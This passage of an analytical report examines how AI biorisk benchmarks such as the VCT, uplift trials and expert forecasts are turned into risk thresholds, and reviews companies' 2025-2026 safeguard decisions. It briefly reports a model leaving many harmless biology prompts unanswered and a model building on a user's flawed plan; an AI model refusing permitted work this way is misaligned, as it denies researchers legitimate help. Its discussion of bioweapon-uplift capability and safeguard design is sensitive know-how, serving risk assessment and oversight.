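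*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, estimates the size of both effects. It considers only individuals or very small groups who make a virus to cause an epidemic. It estimates how many people have each level of training, what share could make such a virus, what share would be stopped, how many would try each year, how often an attack would cause an epidemic, and how many people would die. The AI scenario assumes that models enable an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that they also help produce attack plans that experts judge satisfactory. It assumes no new safeguards.

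| Righetti's estimate | Baseline | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People who could make such a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The brackets show 90% ranges. The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are not laboratory biologists with doctorates, the group that Righetti considers most likely to try. The estimated rate is 0.3 attempts per million capable people a year for that group and at most 0.06 for everyone else, even after doubling the latter to allow for AI.

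A sevenfold increase is serious, but it is smaller than the "orders of magnitude" in AI Frontiers. An increase that large would require assuming that people using a chatbot become nearly as capable as virologists and are at least as willing to attack. Six subject experts and five forecasters who reviewed Righetti's report gave somewhat lower median estimates, with the annual risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

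The scenario is also hypothetical, since Active Site found no such gain. Righetti's 1.0% is an estimate of the risk if a future trial found a much better result, not the risk from a model that has scored well on the VCT.

### Turning a score into a probability

Every estimate of this kind has to convert a test score into the chance of completing a stage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a direct formula as preferable but infeasible, because the links between ability and risk are too complex. It uses a Delphi study instead, in which experts make estimates, compare them with the rest of the group's, and revise them.

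For each benchmark task, the experts consider what broader abilities a model that can do it is likely to have, and which of those would help an attacker at the stage in question. Each expert gives a best guess and a confidence interval. A computer can then draw random values from the intervals, multiply them, and repeat this thousands of times to produce a range for *P*.

Such ranges quickly become wide. If three stages are each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, their product is uncertain by a factor of nearly seven. Uncertainty about the number of attempts and the harm widens the range further.

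Data can narrow such ranges in cybersecurity, where attacks happen constantly. Anterola and colleagues explain that this is impossible in biology because sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that nobody has observed how often they are attempted, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Better methods can make experts' guesses more consistent, but there are no outcomes to check them against. Anterola and colleagues therefore assign no values to *N* or *H* for biology and do not calculate expected casualties.

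### What experts expected from a high VCT score

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which provides the most direct evidence on how experts interpret a benchmark gain. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change if AI reached certain results by early 2026, including matching the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT.

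| Scenario | Median expert's estimate of annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The median expert expected the VCT result to accompany a fivefold rise in risk, from roughly one such epidemic every 330 years to one every 67. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

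The 0.4% applies to the influenza scenario, which is easy to miss because the abstract of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives it soon after the 1.5%. In that scenario, the safeguards removed about nine tenths of the added risk. They were demanding. Leading models had to remain closed, with protections against users who try to get around their restrictions, and major economies had to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen both orders and customers. An AI company acting alone could put only some of these measures in place.

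The median respondent did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

The annual risk had probably not reached 1.5% by the time the survey was published, although the survey, taken literally, implies that it had. People who think a result is five years away tend to imagine it arriving alongside much better AI in general, and they include the danger from those other improvements in their estimates. The result arrived early, in one of the models that Active Site's novices used without finishing more of their tasks.

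A later survey by the same institute supports this interpretation. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters and experts before the results of Active Site's trial were known. By then o3 had matched the top team, but the median estimate of the annual risk was still 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the respondents were different and the definition of a major outbreak also included $1 trillion in damage. The respondents also agreed very little, with half of the answers spread over a two-hundredfold range, from 0.005% to 1%.

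Respondents expected 27% of the novices with models to complete the core tasks and 12% of those without. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Virologists overestimated the novices most, predicting 40% with models and 30% without, while forecasters with strong records predicted 16% and 8%. The groups were small and this was a single trial, so the result doesn't establish that virologists are generally bad at such predictions. Still, a Delphi study that relied only on virologists might have produced stage probabilities that were far too high. Respondents to the two surveys expected the benchmark result later than it came, and they expected the practical benefit too early.

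Parry and colleagues also asked about a much stronger trial result, in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. Given that result, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in the laboratory slightly more than doubled the estimated risk. One possible explanation is that about a third of the baseline risk comes from people whose chances would rise fivefold, and the rest doesn't change. Some of the rest can't depend on novices, because the survey counts accidental releases as human-caused outbreaks.

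### The missing test

Anterola and colleagues looked for a biology test that could replace some of this guesswork. They wanted one on which models still have room to improve, which people outside one company have validated, and which bears directly on the risk. The table gives their assessment of five candidates.

| Test | Room for higher scores | Validated | Part of the chain it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
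| VCT | Yes | Yes | One stage |
| OpenAI's written questions on biological threats | No | Yes | One stage |
| OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench | Yes | Partly | Two stages |
| Anthropic's sequence-modelling test | Yes | Partly | One stage |
| Anthropic's uplift trials with experts | Not applicable | Partly | Five of six stages |

The uplift trials come closest to covering the chain of steps to an attack, but they cover it only on paper, and outsiders can't repeat them. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) does well on the other criteria, and GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 61% left room for improvement, but the test leaves out most of the chain.

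If the evidence existed, Anterola and colleagues would set a trigger that is met when experts' estimates imply that a model has, for example, doubled attackers' overall chance of success. That increase would have to come from the practical stages where attackers now fail. Expert-level performance on the VCT, which models have already reached, would be only a precondition. Nobody has published the stage-by-stage estimates that such a trigger needs.

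In cybersecurity, testers can count how often a model completes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues found no equivalent in biology, where no single test is unsaturated, widely validated and able to cover the whole chain of steps in an attack.

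## Where to set the line on a test result

No single biology test covers a whole attack, so a company that wants to act on scores has to set lines on tests of the individual parts. A line is a score or trial result at which the company does something different, such as adding safeguards or testing further. A policy can name tests without setting a line. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, found that one company planned to measure accuracy on LAB-Bench and WMDP but did not say what score would concern it.

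### What a pass and a fail show

Call a model dangerous if it has crossed the capability threshold, and say that it passes a test if it scores above the line. The value of the result depends on how many dangerous models pass and how many harmless ones do. Bayes' rule combines those two rates with the probability, before the test, that the model is dangerous:

P(dangerous | pass) = P(pass | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(pass)

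Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that 99% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones pass an easy test. Of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 99 of those pass. The other 900 are harmless and 720 of those pass. In total, 819 models pass, and 99 of them (about 12%) are dangerous. Of the 181 that fail, only one (about 0.6%) is dangerous.

Now suppose that 70% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones pass a harder test.

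| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Probability of danger after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 80% | 12% | 0.6% |
| Hard | 70% | 5% | 61% | 3.4% |

Passing the easy, nearly saturated test hardly changes the probability that a model is dangerous, because most harmless models pass too. Failing it is strong evidence that a model is harmless, because dangerous models almost never fail. Passing the hard test is much stronger evidence of danger, but failing it is weaker evidence of harmlessness, because three in ten dangerous models fail it.

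A saturated test is reassuring only when a model fails it, and failures become rarer as harmless models improve. If harmless models passed the easy test 99% of the time, as dangerous ones do, the probability that a model is dangerous would stay at 10% whether it passed or failed.

Nobody can measure these rates properly, because there is no collection of models known to be dangerous. Companies do learn something about harmless models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, set the line on the VCT at the expert baseline of 22.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company had judged to be well below its biology threshold, also scored above that line. Anthropic called the test saturated for this reason, although scores still had plenty of room to rise and could still distinguish between models above the line.

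### How costs set the probability at which to act

Suppose that restricting a harmless model has a cost *R*, and leaving a dangerous model without safeguards has a cost *M*. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, safeguards are worth adding when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *R*, or

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *M*)

If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a needless restriction, the company should restrict the model whenever the probability that it is dangerous is above 10%. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad, the company should restrict the model above 1%.

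A model that passes the easy test has a 12% chance of being dangerous, up from 10% before the test. Although the pass is very weak evidence, the company can still have good reason to add safeguards if missing a dangerous model would be more than about seven times as bad as adding safeguards unnecessarily. If a miss would be 99 times as bad, safeguards are justified whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. A model that fails the hard test still has a 3.4% chance of being dangerous, so that result isn't enough to clear it, but failing the easy test is enough because it brings the chance below 1%.

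The harms of each kind of mistake are hard to estimate, but they are clearly unequal, because a company can remove a filter but can't reverse an epidemic. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic reserves the right to switch the protections off if the model turns out not to need them. It expected its filters to add a moderate amount of computing and to block some legitimate requests within a narrow range of topics. That may understate the disruption to biologists. In SecureBio's refusal tests, one Anthropic model still left about four in ten harmless biology prompts unanswered in November 2026.

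Safeguards also differ in how much harm they do, so a company should not adopt them all at the same probability of danger. If a narrow filter does a hundredth as much harm as a missed danger, it is worth installing once that probability reaches about 1%. If withholding the model does a fifth as much harm as a missed danger, the company should withhold it only above about 17%. Both figures are higher for imperfect safeguards, because *M* should then count only the harm they would prevent.

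### Experts as the yardstick

The most common threshold is the expert baseline, because it is easy to explain and most benchmarks include one. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes comparing models with experts to measure what they know, and with the internet to measure how useful they are. An expert baseline helps measure a model's knowledge, so exceeding it doesn't establish that the model makes anyone more capable.

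The baseline also depends on who took the test and under what conditions, so "better than experts" means something quite different on WMDP than on VCT. WMDP's biology baseline of 60.5% comes from two people working without outside resources, while VCT experts could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialties.

The line can instead be set at a percentile of the experts' scores, which accounts for how much they vary. AI Frontiers reported that GPT-4o outscored 53% of the virologists on the VCT and that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile. Both models would have reached a line at the median, but not one at the 90th percentile. Percentiles stop being useful once a model beats every expert in the sample, as GPT-5.5 did in April 2026, because no later model can rank higher.

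One of Anthropic's lines for Opus 4 illustrates AI Frontiers' objection that some lines are so high that real virologists would fall below them. The company used 33 questions about biological weapons, and its line was matching or exceeding expert performance on more than 80% of them, or 27. Opus 4 did better than the experts on 17, which Anthropic described as well below the level of concern. If the comparison was with the experts' average score, a typical expert would also come out ahead on about half the questions, or 16 or 17. The line would then have cleared a model that answered about as well as a specialist. (Anthropic considered the results unreliable in any case, because people graded the answers.)

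A line somewhat above the expert baseline can reasonably be argued for, because a virologist acts on their own knowledge, whereas a model's knowledge has to pass to a user and some of it gets lost. In the computer-based trial described earlier, novices scored about 5% on the VCT without models and captured a little under 60% of the improvement available from o3. At that rate, a model would have to score about 34% to bring a novice up to the expert baseline of 22%, and o3 had already passed 34% in April 2025. The 34% is a rough figure from ten people, but it suggests how far this argument can raise the line.

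### Multiples of unaided performance

Uplift trials allow a line closer to what the thresholds describe. Anthropic set two lines for its trial of written plans to acquire a biological weapon. An uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 times or more, "or raw uplift ≥ 0.8", would create significant additional risk.

Ho and Berg complained that readers could not tell where these numbers came from. They also pointed out that the internet-only group had scored 25%, so five times as much would be 125%. Anthropic had not given the range of possible scores, and if the maximum is 100%, no model could have reached the upper line by scoring five times as much. The alternative in the quotation, "raw uplift", is ambiguous. If it means a difference of 80 points, the group with the model would need to score 105%. If it means a score of 80%, the line is reachable but only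 ten points above the lower one, since 2.8 times 25% is 70%.

The group with Opus 4 scored 63%, a 2.53-times uplift. This was below the lower line, but Anthropic judged it close enough that it could not rule out needing stronger protections. This judgment was sensible because the ratio depends heavily on the score of a small comparison group. If the internet-only group had scored 22.5% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been exactly 2.8, and the scores had margins of ±13 points.

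The size of the uplift also depends on the scale used. Measured by odds, the share of marks people gained divided by the share they missed, the same result is an uplift of 5.1 times. This does not put Opus 4 over Anthropic's upper line, because Anthropic's lines applied to scores, but a line of "five times" is hard to interpret without knowing what it multiplies.

Anthropic derived the lines from an unpublished threat analysis. It acknowledged that written trials are much weaker evidence than real attempts would be, and said it had kept similar lines for them out of caution. To explain its line, a company would start from a level of risk it is willing to accept. For example, if a model multiplied every lone attacker's chance of success by 2.8, Righetti's baseline of 2,000 expected deaths a year from such attackers would rise by 3,600. That assumption is far too pessimistic, because improving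 written plans does not increase success in the laboratory by the same factor and not every attacker would have the model. But if a company published its own version of this calculation, outsiders could at least dispute the steps.

Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections. This is consistent with their complaint, because a decision based on an unexplained threshold can be right even though it is hard to check.

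Later trials show that a precise threshold can mean little. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials with experts found an uplift of 1.82 times for Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5, against a threshold of 2. Anthropic published no confidence intervals, and the 0.03 gap between Opus 4.5 and the threshold is far too small for a trial of this size to detect.

### Margins below the feared level

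A company can also set its line below the level that concerns it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes a rule that applies stronger protections if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies' frameworks leave different buffers between evaluations and thresholds.

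The buffer has to cover error in the score, ability the testers failed to bring out, and any progress before the next test. Suppose the feared score is 60 on a test the size of the VCT. Two standard errors are about five points. AISI once gained nearly ten points on hacking tasks in two weeks by improving the tools around a model. If a similar gain were possible in biology, the line would have to be at about 45, and lower still to allow for progress.

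The allowance for tools may need to be larger than that. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents may increasingly coordinate several specialised biology tools across a whole project. When Anthropic tested Opus 4 on LAB-Bench, it did not give the model search or biology software, so those scores are for a weaker system than a determined user could assemble.

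The number of attempts can matter even more. On a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, Opus 4 averaged 45%, but scored 81% when testers counted the best of its 30 answers to each question. The model would therefore cross a 60% line only under the second scoring rule. Anthropic used the average because an attacker would not know which answer was right. This is a good reason for questions that are hard to check, but a weaker one for tasks where the user can see whether the answer worked.

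Some companies set two lines instead of one. For long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out concern, a score above 80% as evidence that the model had reached the threshold, and anything in between as requiring more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. When the evidence is ambiguous, a company can report it more honestly with two lines than with one, provided it says how it will handle scores between them.

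If a company doesn't know what score should cause concern, it may compare the new model with its predecessor instead. Anthropic did this for the biological engineering questions, treating performance on a par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as weak reassurance. Opus 4 averaged 45%, close to the older model's 41% given margins of error of eight and ten points. Anthropic warned that such comparisons can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold. Five releases that each gained four points would add up to 20 points without any of them causing concern. Comparing every release with the same old model would prevent this.

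### Rules over several tests

The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on one test. It suggests checking whether a model is significantly better than other resources at five kinds of work: generating or assessing ideas, helping to acquire materials, helping with design, helping with release, and doing biological research on its own. It gives no scores for these and no rule for combining them.

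The rule for combining test results can matter more than the line set for each test. Suppose a company runs five tests like the hard one above, 70% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones pass each test, and the results are independent.

| The company acts if the model passes | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five | 99.8% | 23% |
| At least three | 84% | 0.1% |
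| All five | 17% | Almost none |

Requiring a model to pass every test before treating it as dangerous would miss most dangerous models, even though each test alone is fairly good. Anthropic's rule for LAB-Bench, for example, required the model to match humans on all four chosen tasks. Opus 4 matched them on three but fell well short on reading figures. That weakness would hardly hold back a user who can read figures without help.

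Biology tests overlap, so the table overstates how much each extra test adds. A model that passes the VCT will probably pass VCT-v2, and a company that counted both as separate evidence would be too confident. Counting two failures separately would be the same mistake. Tests of different stages of the work, or a benchmark combined with a trial with human participants, provide more information than several sets of similar questions.

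### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow lines

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) is the most explicit public attempt to turn biology benchmarks into numerical lines. The lab, a Chinese state-backed research institute, sorts models into three zones. Green allows routine release, yellow calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and red means suspending development or release. The lab put numbers only on the yellow lines for biology. These numbers are safety scores, so a model crosses a line by scoring below it.

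The line for laboratory troubleshooting is 41.3%, the average error rate of human experts on two tests. Experts got 61.6% wrong on BioLP-Bench, which asks for the critical mistake in a protocol, and 21% wrong on LAB-Bench's protocol questions. By the published scores, no model got below this line. OpenAI's o4-mini came closest, with an average error rate of about 45%. It beat the experts on BioLP-Bench but did much worse than they did on LAB-Bench. The lab had put little effort into elicitation and thought that better prompting might already bring models below the line.

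The lab set its line for hazardous knowledge at a score of 55%, with lower scores indicating more risk. The score is the average of four numbers: the error rates on WMDP's biology questions and on a test of predicting whether proteins are toxic, and the refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests. The lab calculated the line from the experts' 60.5% accuracy on WMDP, a provisional 80% accuracy on the toxicity test, and refusal rates of 80%. When the formula is applied to the published results, 19 of the 21 model configurations cross the line.

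Crossing a line that nearly every model crosses is weak evidence, like passing the easy test in the Bayes example. All the models exceeded the expert baseline on WMDP, a knowledge test, including Qwen-2.5-7b, a small Alibaba model that scored 73.5%. But the same model found only 8.9% of the mistakes in BioLP-Bench, while experts found 38.4%. A high WMDP score is therefore weak evidence that a model can give practical help.

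Averaging knowledge and refusals into one safety score creates a further problem. o4-mini knows far more than the small Qwen model, but Qwen scores much worse, about 35% to o4-mini's 49%, because it refuses harmful requests much less often. A model that knew everything and refused every harmful request would score 50% and still cross the line. A company needs to know separately what its model can do and how well its safeguards work, since an average could hide a change in either.

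The lab described its lines as preliminary and called for detailed threat modelling before anyone relied on them. It concluded only that it could not rule out most models being in the yellow zone. Shanghai AI Lab's February update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers five risk areas but not biology. The underlying framework reached version 2.0 in July 2026, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), so the lines may have changed.

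### Warning levels before the end state

A proposal from June 2026 would keep thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them, each for a specific bottleneck. Companies would commit to these levels in advance and respond to measurements such as how long a task takes people in an uplift trial or how much a person has to correct the model's work.

The proposal argues that thresholds describing an end state favour a finding of "not crossed", even when a company acts in good faith. No company can ethically test whether its model enables someone to make and use a biological weapon, so all the evidence is indirect. A company needs evidence about the whole process to conclude that its model has crossed the threshold, but it can conclude the opposite by pointing to one step that is missing or uncertain.

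Suppose an attack has five stages, and a company is 80% confident that its model provides enough help with each. If those judgements are independent, the probability that the model provides enough help with all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A company that acts only when this probability exceeds 50% would do nothing, even though it thinks the model probably provides enough help with each stage.

But some of this caution is correct. An attack needs every stage, so good evidence that people using the model still fail at one of them is reassuring. The bias comes from treating an untested stage as if the model had failed it.

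The bias also depends on the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's rule for Opus 4, the company had to show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so missing evidence favoured protection. Anterola and colleagues quote similar language from version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, under which the company needs "a compelling argument" that there is no significant increase in risk. An end-state threshold leads to inaction only if the company also requires proof that the threshold has been crossed before it acts. Acting on a low probability of a crossing, in line with the cost formula, would remove much of the bias without any new levels.

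Vague wording can also make a threshold easier to meet than the company intended. In April 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that many models already provided "significant help" on a literal reading of its threshold for novel weapons. It thought that reading poorly matched the risk it had in mind and said it would probably revise the wording. The company's interpretation therefore mattered at least as much as the structure of the threshold.

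The best argument for intermediate levels is that some safeguards are more burdensome than others. If a filter is worth installing at a 1% probability but withholding the model is justified only at 17%, a company needs more than one trigger. The forum notes that several frameworks already have tiers that prompt action well before risk becomes intolerable, and Google DeepMind's tracked capability levels work similarly. Early levels would also make the improvised government response that SecureBio fears less likely.

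Their main weakness is that progress at one step may not increase the danger. A model that halves the time needed for planning could trigger a warning even if planning was never what stopped attackers. Anterola and colleagues' trigger avoids this by counting only gains at the practical stages. It requires attackers' chance of success to double at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios. A company using it would therefore act when there is about a one-in-ten chance that attackers' chance of success has doubled, which makes sense if the company considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a needless restriction.

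The June proposal gives no levels, and its author claims not to have the expertise to set them. Some existing measurements are suitable, such as the feasibility scores from Anthropic's exercise with teams of experts. No report has scored above 3 out of 10, so a company could set a warning level at 5. It would then have to explain why it chose 5. Anthropic never explained why it chose a multiple of five.

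## What companies did when scores rose, 2025 to 2026

In the main decisions of 2025 and 2026, companies added safeguards without waiting for proof that a model had crossed a biology threshold. They did so either because they could no longer show that the model was below the threshold, or because the risk worried them even though they judged the model to be below it. Over the same period, Anthropic's safeguards grew from filters on a narrow range of weapons questions to a block on almost all of biology.

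### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 against a forerunner of the CB-1 threshold. Some of the results, described in the previous section, were above the company's cutoffs and others were below. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could provide the help described in the threshold, and released the model with the ASL-3 protections.

Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day as Claude Opus 4, kept the standard protections. Its scores on the long virology tasks were in the range that called for further evaluation, so the evidence was incomplete for both models. Anthropic was confident enough that the standard protections were sufficient for Sonnet 4, but not for Opus 4.

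Anthropic has since described Opus 4 as too weak to give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. That doesn't make the 2025 decision a mistake, because Anthropic had built the ASL-3 filters mainly against people with basic training, who have more to gain from a model than specialists do.

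### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

In June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) predicted that upcoming models would reach High. OpenAI still placed o3 below High, although o3 had scored about twice the expert baseline on the VCT. But it had put early versions of the new safeguards on o3, and it used what it learned to improve its filters and the way its staff reviewed suspicious conversations.

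ChatGPT agent followed on July 17. It belonged to the same family as o3 but could also browse the web, run code and work through long tasks. According to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the model as High even though it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

| Test | Comparison | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
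| 350 questions on virology troubleshooting | Human average of 40% | Above the average, but no higher than earlier models |
| 108 questions on errors in published protocols | Median expert score of 42% | Best of the models tested, but below the median expert |
| Questions on practical knowledge | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two |
| 25 selected VCT questions | o3 | Similar |
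| Ten selected World-Class Biology questions | o3, with 1.5 right on average | Four right |

The last row shows the clearest improvement, but it is less impressive than it looks because SecureBio had picked questions that required a long literature search and that o3 usually got wrong, which favours a model built to browse. The agent gained nothing on the virology questions, where a newer and better model might have been expected to score higher.

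Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience by compressing days of reading into minutes. But they found mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars, and they thought a beginner would still need practical skill.

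OpenAI based its decision on accumulated improvement, since none of these results amounted to a crossing. Its earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High, and it reasoned that several steps could take a model over the threshold even if each one looked minor. This is a sensible answer to the frog-boiling problem that Anthropic had described two months earlier. But outsiders cannot check the result, because OpenAI did not say how much total improvement would count as a crossing.

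For models at High, OpenAI had planned several layers of protection. It trained models to give the general public high-level explanations of dual-use work without step-by-step instructions or laboratory troubleshooting. Monitors on all its products could block an answer and send the conversation for review. OpenAI could then suspend the account and, in the worst cases, contact the police. Withholding troubleshooting help matters most here because the VCT tests troubleshooting, and models had become good at it.

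Three weeks after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its reasoning model as High on the same terms, again without definitive evidence that it had reached that threshold. High had become the normal status for a leading OpenAI model. A higher VCT score could no longer trigger anything new in biology, because the next threshold, Critical, concerns novel threats and expert users.

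### Gemini

In August 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer, had reached the early-warning alert for CBRN uplift level 1. The company sets such alerts below the critical level to give itself time to investigate, and it responded with further testing and precautionary safeguards. In November, it judged that the more advanced Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level. The model's answers were accurate and sometimes actionable, but they usually lacked the detail and completeness to significantly help an actor with few resources.

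The three companies described much the same situation in different terms. OpenAI treated its model as having crossed the threshold, Anthropic could not rule out that its model had, and Google DeepMind reported an alert. Each company added protections while it was still unclear whether its model had crossed the threshold, so the official labels alone make the companies' disagreement look larger than it was.

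### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, available to everyone, had extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards in Claude Mythos 5 and at first limited it to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure (*Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*).

Anthropic readily decided to treat Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It had treated earlier models that way and would have needed compelling evidence to place this one below it. Mythos 5 scored 56% on the VCT, and 77% and 91% on the two long virology tasks, where the threshold was 80%. Earlier models had scored higher than 77% on the first of these tasks, and Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps the grading rewarded.

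The CB-2 threshold was much harder to judge. Anthropic's strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed it came from an exercise in defending a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of whom specialized in plant disease, each worked for 16 hours with Mythos 5 and a partner who was expert in using language models. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools.

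Anthropic read this as a sign that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result is weaker evidence for that than it appears. With six pairs, at least two generalist pairs would finish ahead of every specialist pair by chance one time in five (4 of the 20 possible orderings of generalists and specialists). There was also no group without the model, so the exercise can't show that the specialists would otherwise have won. The result is worrying mainly because it agrees with other evidence. Experts who probed the model for weaknesses called it the strongest they had evaluated, and several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

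The evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold was about its judgement. The model recombined published ideas well but rarely produced one that reviewers thought was new. It tended to build on a user's plan even when it had noticed a flaw. In a separate exercise, five teams used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had at least one critical gap. Anthropic could not test any of the designs physically.

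Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was near the border of CB-2 but had not crossed it, and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It also expected the model to speed up well-resourced expert teams developing a novel weapon and to materially improve their chances of success. These statements are consistent only because Anthropic defined CB-2 by whether a model can replace a scarce specialist. A model can increase the danger by making a team of specialists much more productive, even if it can't replace any of them.

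Anthropic based its safeguards for Fable 5 on the danger the model posed rather than on its formal classification. It applied the ASL-3 filters and added new classifiers that covered biology far more broadly. When the new classifiers are triggered in Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model answers instead. The company judged the remaining risk of novel weapons to be low, though higher than for any previous model. It also conceded that a determined and sophisticated state might well be able to steal the model, in which case the filters would not help.

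*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* takes this decision as proof that CB-1 and CB-2 were not the only triggers for protective measures. That is true, and in this case it made the public safer. But it also means that Anthropic could have left out the new classifiers without breaking any published rule.

### Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

In September, Anthropic again judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, and in November it reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.2. The November decision drew on the exercise with expert teams described earlier, in which the model saved a great deal of time but the plans scored low for feasibility. According to the system card, Mythos 5.2 also still cited papers that were only superficially related to the problem.

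The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what number would have changed it. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from this evidence. Feasibility seems to have mattered most, but the company has published no feasibility score at which it would treat CB-2 as crossed. The objection also applies to Mythos 5, where Anthropic reached the same conclusion on closer evidence.

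Mythos 5.2 remained available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 85.1% on a protein-design test, up from 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. The mainstream Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on the same test with its safeguards off, which was also higher than Mythos 5.1. A restricted model can therefore lose its lead over mainstream models within a couple of releases, and the mainstream models then need comparable protection.

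OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, dated September 3, announced that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. None of its seven main points concerns a biology threshold, and a Critical finding in biology would surely have been one of them. OpenAI also added a safeguard relevant to biology, which lets the model refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

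GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Neither SecureBio's tests nor the two pandemic scientists' assessment suggested a sudden jump in biology capability. The scientists' assessment is more relevant to the Critical threshold than the VCT score is, because they were looking for new ideas about threats.

### VCT scores beside the decisions

| Model | VCT score | Status in biology | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
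| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | Below High | Early versions of the High safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent | Similar to o3 on 25 selected questions | Treated as High | Full High safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | CB-1 not ruled out | ASL-3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | CB-1 not ruled out | ASL-3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | Short of CB-2, a clearer judgement than for Mythos 5 | Restricted access |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 56% | Treated as CB-1; near the border of CB-2 | Restricted access for Mythos 5; ASL-3 and broad biology classifiers for Fable 5 |
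| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 61% | No distinct step up, in SecureBio's view | Several variants tested, with different safeguards |

The scores come from different testers, and Anthropic tested its own models, so gaps of a few points between companies mean little. Even so, a model's status did not follow its score. ChatGPT agent scored about the same as o3 on the VCT but had a different status. Mythos 5 scored one point lower than Mythos Preview, but Anthropic found the CB-2 judgement fairly clear for Mythos Preview and difficult for Mythos 5. Outside testers saw little new in the model with the highest score in the table.

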